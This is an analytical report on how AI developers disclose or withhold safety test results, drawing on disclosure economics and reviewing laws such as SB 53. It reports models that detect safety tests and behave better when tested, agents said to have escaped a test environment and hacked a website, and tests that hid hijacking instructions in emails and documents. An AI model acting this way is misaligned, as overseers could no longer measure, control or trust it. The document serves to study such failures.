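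*Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* found that when a later regulation introduced compulsory warning labels, shoppers bought less of the breakfast cereals that carried them. The results for chocolate and cookies were inconclusive. The researchers take this to mean that labels matter when the information is unexpected. Shoppers presumably knew that chocolate was unhealthy but had not assumed the worst about cereal.

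Food labels are cheap, but health plans pay more to publish information about their quality. Health maintenance organizations are American insurers that usually cover care only from doctors in their own network, and patients find the quality of that care hard to judge. Jin followed 901 of these plans from 1991 to 1998 in *Competition and disclosure incentives*. A plan could ask a non-profit body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, to inspect it and publish the result. By the end of 1998, only 36% of plans had applied.

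Cost explains part of this. The fee was $10,000, and preparation cost another $20,000 to $90,000. The plans that applied covered 69% of all patients in such plans, as one would expect if larger companies could spread the expense over more members.

But the committee also invited plans to publish standard figures, such as rates of breast cancer screening, without charging a fee, and only about 30% did so each year. Plans still had to spend money collecting the figures from doctors. Jin used the number of doctors per patient as one indicator of that expense, and it was not significantly lower among the plans that took part. A flat cost therefore explains participation in the inspections better than it explains publication of the figures.

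Publication also varied with competition, although in the simplest models of verified disclosure it should not. After allowing for differences in cost and demand, Jin found that in counties with more competing plans, a smaller share of them published, though the first to publish did so earlier. Jin suggests that plans used publication to set themselves apart, with some selling proven quality and others appealing to customers who cared less about it. If so, a company may stay silent because it has chosen to compete on something else, and not because it dislikes disclosure. Jin warns, however, that the relationship may not be causal, since the same hidden features of a county could affect both competition and publication.

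Good plans may also have had a reason to stay silent. Jung argues in *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* that a plan known for excellent care may attract the sickest patients, who cost the most to treat. This cost falls mainly on good plans, which makes silence easier to sustain.

Weak plans were still the most likely to withdraw, according to research by Harvard Medical School and Public Citizen, an American consumer group. As many as half of the plans that published their scores one year stopped the next, and poor plans were at least three times as likely to stop as the best ones. An attentive reader would have noticed the missing score and inferred that the plan had done badly. The plans that withdrew may have expected few readers to notice, or they may have thought that publishing a bad score would do more damage than raising suspicion.

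### Restaurants that hid an A

In most of these cases, the weakest have the strongest motive to hide, but restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, behaved differently. In 2011 the county began grading their hygiene from A to D and let each restaurant decide whether to post its grade online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016), which used inspection results from 2007 to 2013, found that only 58% of inspections under the new system led to a posted grade. The inspector had already determined the grade, so posting it presumably cost very little.

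Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post their grades, but among those with an A, the cleaner ones posted less often than those that had only just earned it. The American Economic Association notes in its account of the study that a restaurant with no posted grade could be one of the cleanest in the city.

A flat cost of posting or naive diners would give the best restaurants the most reason to post their grades, so neither explains why the cleanest ones leave theirs off. Missing information can't explain it either, since all of these restaurants had a result. Bederson and colleagues considered other explanations and concluded that some restaurants were signaling and others countersignaling. The cleanest were countersignaling, because diners might take a posted A for a bare pass.

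Countersignaling requires outside information, and Jin and Leslie give evidence of one source, chain reputation, in an article for Choices, an agricultural economics magazine. Chain restaurants had better hygiene than others even before an earlier grading system began, because they had a reputation to protect. Diners who already trust a chain learn little from its A grade.

If the leading AI developers behaved like these restaurants, readers would have no reason to suspect a well-regarded company because it stayed silent. That would also help weak developers if readers could not tell which silent companies deserved their reputation. But an AI developer that can publish an exact score has less reason to stay silent than a restaurant that can post only an A.

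### From diners to readers of system cards

Hiding should be harder for leading AI developers because there are only a few of them, so readers can ask about each one instead of guessing from the average of a large silent group. In Jin's results, the share of plans that published was higher in counties with fewer plans, which might suggest that less competition favors publishing. But those counties were also more likely to have either every plan publish or none, partly because a small group agrees by chance more often than a large one. For the same reason, if all of a handful of AI companies published, or all stayed silent, that would be weaker evidence of an equilibrium than the same pattern among hundreds of restaurants.

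The strongest evidence of naive readers comes from laboratory participants, filmgoers and shoppers, but many of the people who decide whether an AI developer prospers know far more. Jin reports that large employers such as Xerox required or requested accreditation from health plans, and a company buying AI services can similarly insist on test results. If naive readers accounted for a tenth of what a developer stood to gain, the example with scores implies that only the bottom 9% of developers would hide their results because of them. However, those developers would have the worst records, so they are the ones a regulator would most want to find.

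Experience may also matter more than expertise. Receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues were too trusting until they had received repeated feedback. Someone who watches a film that was withheld from critics finds out within two hours whether it is good. But someone who reads a system card that omits a test may never learn its result, so even specialists get little practice in judging what an omission means.

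AI developers publish repeatedly, and readers can compare each system card with the one before. The participants in Berlin moved toward the predicted behavior within 15 rounds, which suggests that developers could also learn when to publish. But the health plans show that a history of publishing does not prevent a company from stopping when its results are poor. An AI developer can also hide this more easily than a health plan could, by replacing a test that makes it look bad with a new one.

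The largest difference between these studies and AI safety testing is who designs the test. Experimenters assigned the productivities in the Berlin experiment, county inspectors graded the restaurants, and a salad dressing's fat content does not depend on what its maker wants to report. A sender with a bad result could hide it only by staying silent. These studies are therefore evidence about whether senders pool by staying silent, but they provide little evidence about whether senders pool by publishing results that look alike.

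Health plans are the closest comparison to AI developers. More than 60% of the plans that applied for accreditation received the top status, so patients had little to distinguish one approved plan from another. Until 1998, plans could also submit figures without an outside audit, and the public couldn't tell which figures those were. AI developers have more freedom than the plans did, since they often choose the test as well as report the score. Diners could have told an A from a C if every restaurant in Maricopa County had posted its grade, but weak AI developers could still be hard to recognize even if every developer published a system card.

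## Can readers tell strong AI developers from weak ones?

Readers can learn about a developer's safety record from whether it publishes test results and from what those results contain. Either one alone would distinguish strong developers from weak ones if it varied reliably with their records.

### Who publishes?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 had some disclosure, but no result that could be matched to the model.

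Only nine of the 31 results were available by launch. The other 22 could have come later because the need for confidentiality fell with time, or because developers tend to release models first and test them afterward.

Western developers seem to publish more safety results than Chinese ones. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers, most of them Western, and found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare the safety of successive versions. However, it counted providers, which can qualify by publishing results for only some of their models, whereas SemiAnalysis checked every release. The nine Chinese companies published 31 results between them, so all nine might qualify by the same count. The gap is probably real, but smaller than a comparison of 3.6% with seven in nine suggests.

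Counts also depend on what qualifies as disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded open models, which anyone can run on their own computers. It found a model card for 99.6% of them and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. But in a sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing such models, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found many mentions of safety testing and few detailed descriptions. A mention may not include any results. For example, when Google announced Gemini Flash 2.0, it described a review by its safety committee but, as *EvalCards* (2025) notes, gave no concrete findings and did not name the tests, so a weak developer could have written the same description.

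Some Western developers have released leading models without a card. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released Grok 4 without one. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. It has since published several cards, including one for Grok 4.1 that corrected an error in its earlier reporting. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents these documents as trading cards, includes 28 from nine laboratories, among them xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The site has only a selection of cards, so it does not show how often laboratories publish them.

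Developers publish less about AI agents, products that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy and reports that developers disclosed safety evaluations for only four. Leon Staufer, who led the study, points out that much of an agent's behavior comes from its tools, memory and planning, not just from the underlying model. A long model card may therefore reveal little about the product that customers buy.

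### A retreat from openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover much more than safety, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the fall reflects stricter indicators, but some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

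The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Among health plans, those with poor scores were the most likely to withdraw, but an AI company's withdrawal is not a reliable sign of a weak record. Anthropic, one of the two AI companies that submitted a report in 2024 but left Stanford's researchers to compile one in 2025, gets the best overall grade in the safety index discussed below.

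Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. This resembles the conformity in Bernheim's model.

The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers insist on more information, which makes openness more valuable. The scores would also fit another explanation, that these companies have less of a technical lead to protect and so lose less by being open.

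Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in transparency between companies mainly to how much each one prioritizes it, rather than to industry-wide incentives. In models of disclosure, this corresponds to differences in how much each company loses by giving up confidentiality. Readers cannot observe that loss, so they can infer little about a developer's safety record from its silence.

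### Does publication track safety?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison of how much developers disclose with how safe they are. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded the companies in six areas.

Information Sharing includes published rules for a model's behavior, incident reports and participation in voluntary agreements. Risk Assessment covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks on them. Current Harms covers privacy, safeguards, the company's record of serious incidents, and safety benchmarks run by outside researchers.

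| Company | Information Sharing | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | C- |
| xAI | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | D- | F | F |

Companies that share more information tend to have better grades for Current Harms. The correlation between the companies' rankings in Information Sharing and Current Harms is 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. But this depends on the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.32, which could easily arise by chance with so few companies.

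Risk Assessment is closer to what readers find in a system card. Its correlation with Current Harms is 0.64 across all nine companies and −0.35 among the lower six. Meta and xAI scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba on Risk Assessment but lower on Current Harms. The experts marked Meta down for failing to protect children, and xAI because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. A company could accurately report its tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons and still have such failures, so the two scores partly measure different kinds of safety.

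The index also has a circularity, which the institute acknowledges: companies control most of the evidence, so graders often cannot tell whether a company does little or reveals little. They gave four companies an F for Risk Assessment largely because they found so little to assess, in effect treating silence as bad news, much as buyers do in the unraveling models.

The correlations are highest where grades depend most on published documents. Information Sharing has a correlation of 0.92 with Risk Assessment and 0.98 with Safety Frameworks, which consists mostly of companies' published plans. Some correlation would appear even if disclosure and actual safety were unrelated. If they also varied equally between companies, a grade that weighted them equally would have a correlation of 0.71 with disclosure.

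The institute's survey raises the same problem. The five companies that answered it are the five with the highest overall grades. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. However, graders saw the answers as part of their evidence, and answering the survey was one of the indicators. 2026 was the first year xAI did not answer, and its grade dropped from D to F. It may have stopped because it had little good to report, or its grade may have fallen partly because it stopped.

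Tests by outsiders avoid most of this circularity. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI scored best on the outside benchmarks, while DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse. A Just Security article advocating restrictions on Chinese AI describes tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. DeepSeek also published the least. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

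Publication and outside test results agree at the extremes but less well in between. Alibaba did better on the benchmarks than the graders had expected, although its grade for Information Sharing is barely above DeepSeek's. A reader who judged only by how much the two companies shared would rate them about the same.

Outsiders can also fill some of the gaps in what developers publish. Z.ai reported no results on whether attackers could hijack its GLM-5.2 model when it worked as an agent. CAISI tested this by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Anyone with enough skill can run such tests on a model whose files are public, so a gap in the published results hides less about an open model than about a closed one.

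### Reporting the best of five tests

When developers do publish, readers have to work out how each one chose its results. Suppose that a developer's true safety score is 50 and that each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer runs five tests and reports only the best result, its published score averages about 62. That is higher than the average of 60 for a stronger developer that has a true score of 60 and runs and reports a single test.

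In this example, the weaker developer publishes the higher score about 55% of the time. If it reported a single test, as the stronger developer does, that would fall to 24%. With 20 tests to choose from, its published score would average 69. The advantage is smaller when tests have errors in common, as they might if they used similar questions. If half the error variance is common to all five tests, the best result averages 58.

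Selection does little harm if readers know about it. They can subtract 12 points from a developer's best score out of five. If both developers report their best of five, their reported scores average 62 and 72, and the weaker one scores higher only 14% of the time. Selection becomes a problem when readers don't know how many tests a developer ran, which Milgrom's skeptical buyer needs to know.

Readers of AI safety reports rarely have enough information to tell strong developers from weak ones. No widely used standard governs how developers document dangerous-capability tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies usually disclose some evaluations but explain little about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions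 may score well for that reason alone.

Developers also differ in the risks they test. Meta's testing omitted manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's experts, and xAI published no data on whether its model could automate AI research. One expert complained that companies do not discuss how they choose the risks they measure. None of this proves that any developer hid a bad result. A company may skip a test because it is expensive or because it thinks the risk is remote, and readers cannot distinguish such an omission from a strategic one.

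### Results that readers cannot compare

If readers cannot rank developers from their reports, they can confuse strong developers with weak ones, even when the reports differ. Many of the comparisons that *Silent Updates* describes are between a company's new model and its earlier ones. Google compared the safety of Gemini 3.1 Pro with that of Gemini 3 Pro, Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3, and Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with earlier versions of Opus. These comparisons can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is safer than a competitor's.

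Suppose one developer reports that harmful answers fell from 4% to 2% on its own test, and another reports a fall from 10% to 5% on a different test. Both halved their rate, but the second test may contain harder requests, so a reader who sees only the two reports can't tell which model is safer.

The results may also describe a different model from the one a customer is using. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. According to Google's documentation, one kind of model name "always points to the latest stable model". A customer who read a safety report in March could be using a successor by June. Even an accurate report therefore loses value unless the developer says which version it covers and tests the next one.

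### "Below the threshold"

Developers often summarize a set of test results by reporting only that the model is below some danger threshold. By Grossman's argument, readers should assume that the model is only just below it. But because of noise in the tests, a model can also pass when it is really above the threshold.

In this example, higher scores mean greater danger, the threshold is 40, and the random error is the same as before. A model whose true score is 45 should fail, but it has a 31% chance of passing a single test. If the developer can run five tests and report any pass, the chance rises to 84%. A safer model with a true score of 35 has a 69% chance of passing if its developer runs only one test. The more dangerous model is therefore more likely to be released with a passing result. Publishing every score would expose the difference, because the dangerous model's results would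 average about 45.

Readers also need to know where the threshold is. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that companies rarely give numerical thresholds and that Meta does not disclose some of its thresholds. Two developers may both report that their models are below "high" risk but mean different things by "high". A developer may be vague for reasons other than wanting to look safer. An exact threshold for biological weapons might tell an attacker which abilities a model lacks, and the boundary may be hard to define.

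### With and without safeguards

A model can be safe because it lacks the capability to cause harm or because safeguards prevent it from using that capability. Developers can test for the capability by removing the safeguards, and test whether the safeguards work by leaving them on. Dillon Bowen and co-authors have argued that developers should report both results.

To compare developers, readers need test results both with and without safeguards. Suppose two models each answer 2% of dangerous requests with safeguards on, but without them one gives expert help with a pathogen and the other makes basic mistakes. If the developers publish only the 2% figure, readers can't tell that only the first model would pose a serious threat if an attacker got around the safeguards. Publishing only the results without safeguards is equally unhelpful, because they don't show how well a developer protects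 the public.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the leading companies test "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained not to refuse requests. These tests help readers only if the developer publishes the results and says which version produced them. Safeguards on open models deserve particular caution, because anyone who has the files can try to remove them.

### Results without names

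Even detailed test results don't let readers tell developers apart if testers remove the developers' names. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has found serious risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymized most of the results it reported.

In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It classed one as "controllable" risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, which leaves two outside these classes. A reader who knew only these totals would give each model a 60% chance of being medium risk, whoever made it. The reader would learn that the industry has a problem but would have no reason to think better or worse of any company.

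Anonymity could still persuade developers to take part in tests they would otherwise refuse, and a developer that learns its own result can fix its model. But anonymity also means that customers do not know which developer is weak, although the testers do.

### Models that recognize tests

Some test results are misleading even when a developer publishes all of them. A model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

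*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Neo Research, an AI safety laboratory in Singapore, found this by placing models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The reasoning from DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, and results varied sharply between models.

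This variation can hide differences in safety. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, its developer will measure a failure rate of 1%. A second model also never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but it suspects one in half of test cases and misbehaves in 2% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is also 1%. Even if both developers publish everything they found, readers will think the models are equally safe, when the first is five times as likely to misbehave in ordinary use.

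Readers could correct for this if they knew how often each model suspected a test, but the correction becomes unreliable when a model nearly always does. If a model suspected a test in 96% of cases, it would suspect nothing in only about 40 of 1,000 tests, and passing all 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%.

These figures assume the worst case, since a model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behavior. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem for tests of knowledge, unless the model deliberately answers badly. But it could make the reports of both strong and weak developers less informative, even if neither wants confidentiality.

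### Predictions and observations

The table sets the main explanations for silence and look-alike reports beside what AI developers have done.

| Explanation | Who stays silent | What silence means | What reports look like | What AI developers have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cost, results that readers cannot check | Everyone, or only weak developers | Nothing, or a weak record | Smaller as the cost rises, but still convincing | Chinese developers publish little. Most large Western ones publish, some at great length |
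| Flat cost, results that readers can check | Developers with poor results | A poor result | Exact scores that differ | DeepSeek and Mistral share little and test badly. Alibaba shares little and tests better |
| Costs that vary and that readers cannot see | Weak developers and secretive strong ones | Little | Good and bad results | Openness varies widely and seems to depend on company priorities |
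| Doubt about whether results exist | Untested developers and those with poor results | Mildly bad news | Scores above a cutoff | No safety disclosure for 813 of 857 Chinese models. Some may have had private tests |
| Dislike of being known | Possibly everyone | Nothing if everyone is silent | Similar and general | Thresholds are often vague, but some companies publish unflattering findings |
| Fear of standing out | Most developers, or few | Little | Close to the usual length and tone | Five large developers score mid-table on transparency |
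| Fear that rivals will speed up | Advanced developers more than others | Little about safety | Few warnings | The most advanced laboratories publish the most |
| Countersignaling | The best and the worst | Strength or weakness | Bare passes from middling developers | Developers with the best grades publish the most |
| Naive readers | Developers with the worst results | A worse record than naive readers assume | Good results only | Nobody has measured how readers value silent AI developers |
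| Selective or coarse reporting | Nobody | Does not arise | Good results whatever the record | Many scores, with few details of how developers chose or ran the tests |

Countersignaling fits worst. If the best developers relied on their reputations, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would publish less than the companies trailing them, but they publish more. Fear of rivals also explains poorly which developers issue system cards, though it could explain why a developer withholds a particular dangerous finding, since outsiders would not know the finding existed.

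The best candidate for pooled silence is China, where companies with different results on outside tests have behaved almost identically, publishing nothing for the great majority of their models. Spence's model allows this when readers regard silence as normal for one group of companies, even if they would hold it against another. In the West, news coverage of Grok 4's missing model card suggests that readers do hold silence against a leading laboratory. These different expectations could be self-sustaining even if Chinese and Western companies disliked disclosure equally.

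Among large Western developers, pooling by publication is the greater concern. Their reports differ in length and candor, and readers can use these differences to some extent. But the same published number could be an honest good result, the best of several results, or a good result from a model that recognized the test. To tell these apart, readers would need a list of every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned, with the version of the model tested and how often the model recognized that it was being tested.

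The hardest thing to establish is whether a developer that publishes no results has withheld them or never had any. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the earlier example, and developers publish results for 3.6% of models, as SemiAnalysis found. If developers had tested every model and a flat cost of publishing kept the other results unpublished, that cost would have to be 48 points, and readers would value an unpublished model at 48. If publishing were free and some models had no results, about 93% of models would have to be untested, and readers would value an unpublished model at 49.

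Under either explanation, therefore, the developer discloses equally little, and readers view its silence in almost the same way. The difference is whether the developer knows how dangerous its model is and is withholding that, or has released the model without finding out.

Readers can rarely tell strong developers from weak ones by statements that developers make or that others make about them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous source's claim that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release without telling outsiders. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. xAI's statement that it had tested Grok 4 was equally hard to check, because a developer that had run no tests could have said the same.

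## Do disclosure laws and outside tests prevent pooling?

Governments have two main ways to make AI developers easier to tell apart. They can require developers to publish their test results, or have outsiders run the tests so that developers can't choose which results to report. Lawsuits can also expose a poor safety record, or help to hide one if they end in a secret settlement.

### What the laws require

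California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card. It must also publish a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one.

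"Catastrophic" here means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The duty therefore does not cover most of the everyday failures that lowered Meta's and xAI's grades in the safety index.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

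Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so it will not help a customer compare two companies.

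New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's redaction clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), matches California's almost word for word. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, but it exempts those reports from public-records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.

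The European Union relies more on regulators. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send full reports on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess these models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find one after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules.

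Enforcement of disclosure laws has barely begun. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attorney general announced the unit only in November. California's SB 53 faced an early test when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

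### When silence is no longer an option

If every developer has to publish, each one bears the confidentiality cost, k, whatever its record. When results are verifiable, a duty to publish largely prevents pooling. In the example with scores from 0 to 100 and k = 10, developers scoring below 20 would stay silent if publishing were voluntary, but a duty to publish exact scores lets readers tell a 3 from a 17.

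A fine has the same effect only if it is at least as large as k. A fine worth 4 points would lower the cutoff for publishing from 20 to 12, and developers below 12 would rather pay it than publish. BillTrack50 gives SB 53's maximum penalty as $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer would probably fear the publicity of breaking the law more than the fine.

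Compulsory publication is less effective when readers cannot check the results. In the Spence example with k = 6, a strong developer that publishes voluntarily needs a programme of 2 to stand out, because a weak developer would have to incur k to imitate it. Under a mandate, the weak developer incurs k whether or not it imitates, so the strong developer needs a programme of 5 and its payoff falls from 2 to −1.

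Strong developers may not think this worthwhile. If more than half of developers are strong, the strong ones do better when everyone files the smallest report the law allows, and the undefeated-equilibrium rule selects that outcome. Readers would then have a report from every company but couldn't tell which companies were weak. D1 predicts that strong developers would still separate themselves if the tests allow a programme of 5.

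If the tests have a ceiling, a mandate can leave readers with less information. With a ceiling of 2 and k = 6, strong developers can publish voluntarily while weak ones stay silent. Once the law imposes k on everyone, a weak developer gains by matching the largest programme that readers can recognize, and readers can no longer tell the two apart. But with the same k, everyone might have stayed silent without the mandate, so it does harm here only if developers would otherwise have separated.

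SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a false report is exposed with probability q, and exposure causes a loss R. Without a mandate, even a costless report is credible if the expected penalty for a false one, qR, plus k is at least V, the value of being thought strong. With a mandate, qR alone must be at least V. A $1 million fine adds little to R. The law may do more to raise q, because it requires developers to keep unredacted copies and protects employees who report problems. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reassure strong developers that fear punishment for honest mistakes.

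### How redaction turns silence into look-alike reports

Suppose a law requires every developer to publish a report but lets it redact its score. Revealing the score still subtracts k = 10 from the developer's payoff, while redacting it subtracts nothing, so the choice is the same as the one between publishing and silence. Developers scoring below 20 redact, and readers value them at 10. They are still pooled, but through redacted reports instead of silence.

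Requiring a developer to justify a redaction lowers its payoff from redacting. If the explanation and the risk of a challenge lower that payoff by j, the cutoff becomes 2(k − j), so a j of 4 reduces it from 20 to 12. The effect depends on whether anyone examines the justifications. If nobody does, a developer can write "trade secrets" beside a deleted paragraph, and j is close to zero.

Legitimate secrets also let other developers hide poor scores. Suppose revealing a score costs nothing, but one developer in ten has to redact its score for security reasons unrelated to how good the score is. Readers then value a redacted report at about 24, and every other developer scoring below 24 redacts too. About two-thirds of the redactions are made to hide a poor score. The arithmetic is the same as when one developer in ten has no results, but here every developer has tested its model and published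 a report.

California requires developers to describe what they removed, which could help readers tell these cases apart. Security is a plausible reason to withhold details of how a safety filter works, but a less plausible reason to withhold the percentage of attacks it stopped. If readers assumed that a withheld percentage was a bad one, developers with reasonable scores would have a reason to publish theirs.

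Redaction may matter less than the fact that developers are required to publish only summaries. A developer that chooses its own tests and thresholds can truthfully report that its model is below the threshold without redacting anything. SB 53 encourages developers to match industry best practice in these disclosures but does not require them to. The legislature found that existing reports are not consistent enough, yet the law does not specify a common test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out the law, treats how much detail frameworks should contain as an open question, and whether readers can compare companies depends heavily on the answer.

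### Does compulsory disclosure discourage testing?

A developer that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to test. Daughety and Reinganum note that Polinsky and Shavell studied this effect with a model in which firms decide whether to investigate their products.

Suppose developers don't know their scores until they pay 10 for a test. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Even if nobody else tests, this option is worth 12.5, which is more than the test costs, so developers test. Once everyone tests, readers take silence as a score of 0, and every result becomes known.

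Now suppose the law requires every developer that tests to publish its score. Readers no longer suspect a developer without a result of hiding one, so they value it at 50. A developer that tests would also score 50 on average, but would have spent 10 on the test. No developer tests, so the law leaves readers with no information.

This depends on developers knowing nothing about their scores before testing. If they already knew their scores and needed a test only to prove them, the 10 would work like a flat confidentiality cost, and developers with scores above 20 would still test and publish. AI developers fall between these extremes, since experience with earlier models and results from training give them some idea of what a test will find.

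Developers also need test results to improve their models. If a test is worth more to a developer's engineering work than it costs, the developer will still run it under compulsory publication, unless it also fears what readers will conclude. The objection that compulsory publication discourages testing applies more to in-depth tests that a developer does not need for its own work, such as a long attempt to find out whether a model can hide its abilities.

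SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that has promised a test cannot quietly skip it. But each company writes its own framework, so one that worries about the result can promise less testing. Requiring a minimum set of tests would remove that choice, though it could not make developers carry them out creatively.

### Who decides whether an outside test comes out?

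An outside evaluator can reduce doubt about whether a result exists, but only if it is free to report its findings and readers know that it ran a test. The Future of Life Institute collected companies' rules on this in November 2025, mostly from company documents and survey answers.

| Developer | Did it name outside evaluators? | When could they publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | After company review and possible redaction |
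| OpenAI | Yes | Freely for independent tests of a released model; with approval for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | No | No publication right listed; company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | No | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Yes | Freely after release |

The indicator had no entry on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai's rule was among the most permissive, but Z.ai named as its evaluator CAICT, the Chinese institute that anonymized most of the results it published.

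When a developer names its evaluators, readers can ask them what happened to their reports. Otherwise, an unfavorable report can go unpublished without readers noticing. A developer that hires five evaluators and lets only the most favorable one publish would gain the same advantage as one that reports only the best of five tests.

OpenAI's rules illustrate a trade-off between evaluators' access and their independence. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave some evaluators a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, but they had signed confidentiality agreements and needed approval to publish. Evaluators who tested the released model on their own needed no approval, but they had only ordinary customers' access, which reveals less. METR did publish its full report on GPT-5, so a right of approval does not always lead to suppression. OpenAI made the final decision about what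 to include in its own system card.

Even published findings may have few visible consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The study counted a response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, only if the company had documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding.

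Some developers may have fixed the problem without announcing it. An announcement would confirm that the criticism was right and might show attackers where to look. But without one, readers cannot tell a developer that fixed the problem from one that did nothing. If the finding names developers, readers can still use it to tell them apart, whether or not the developers respond.

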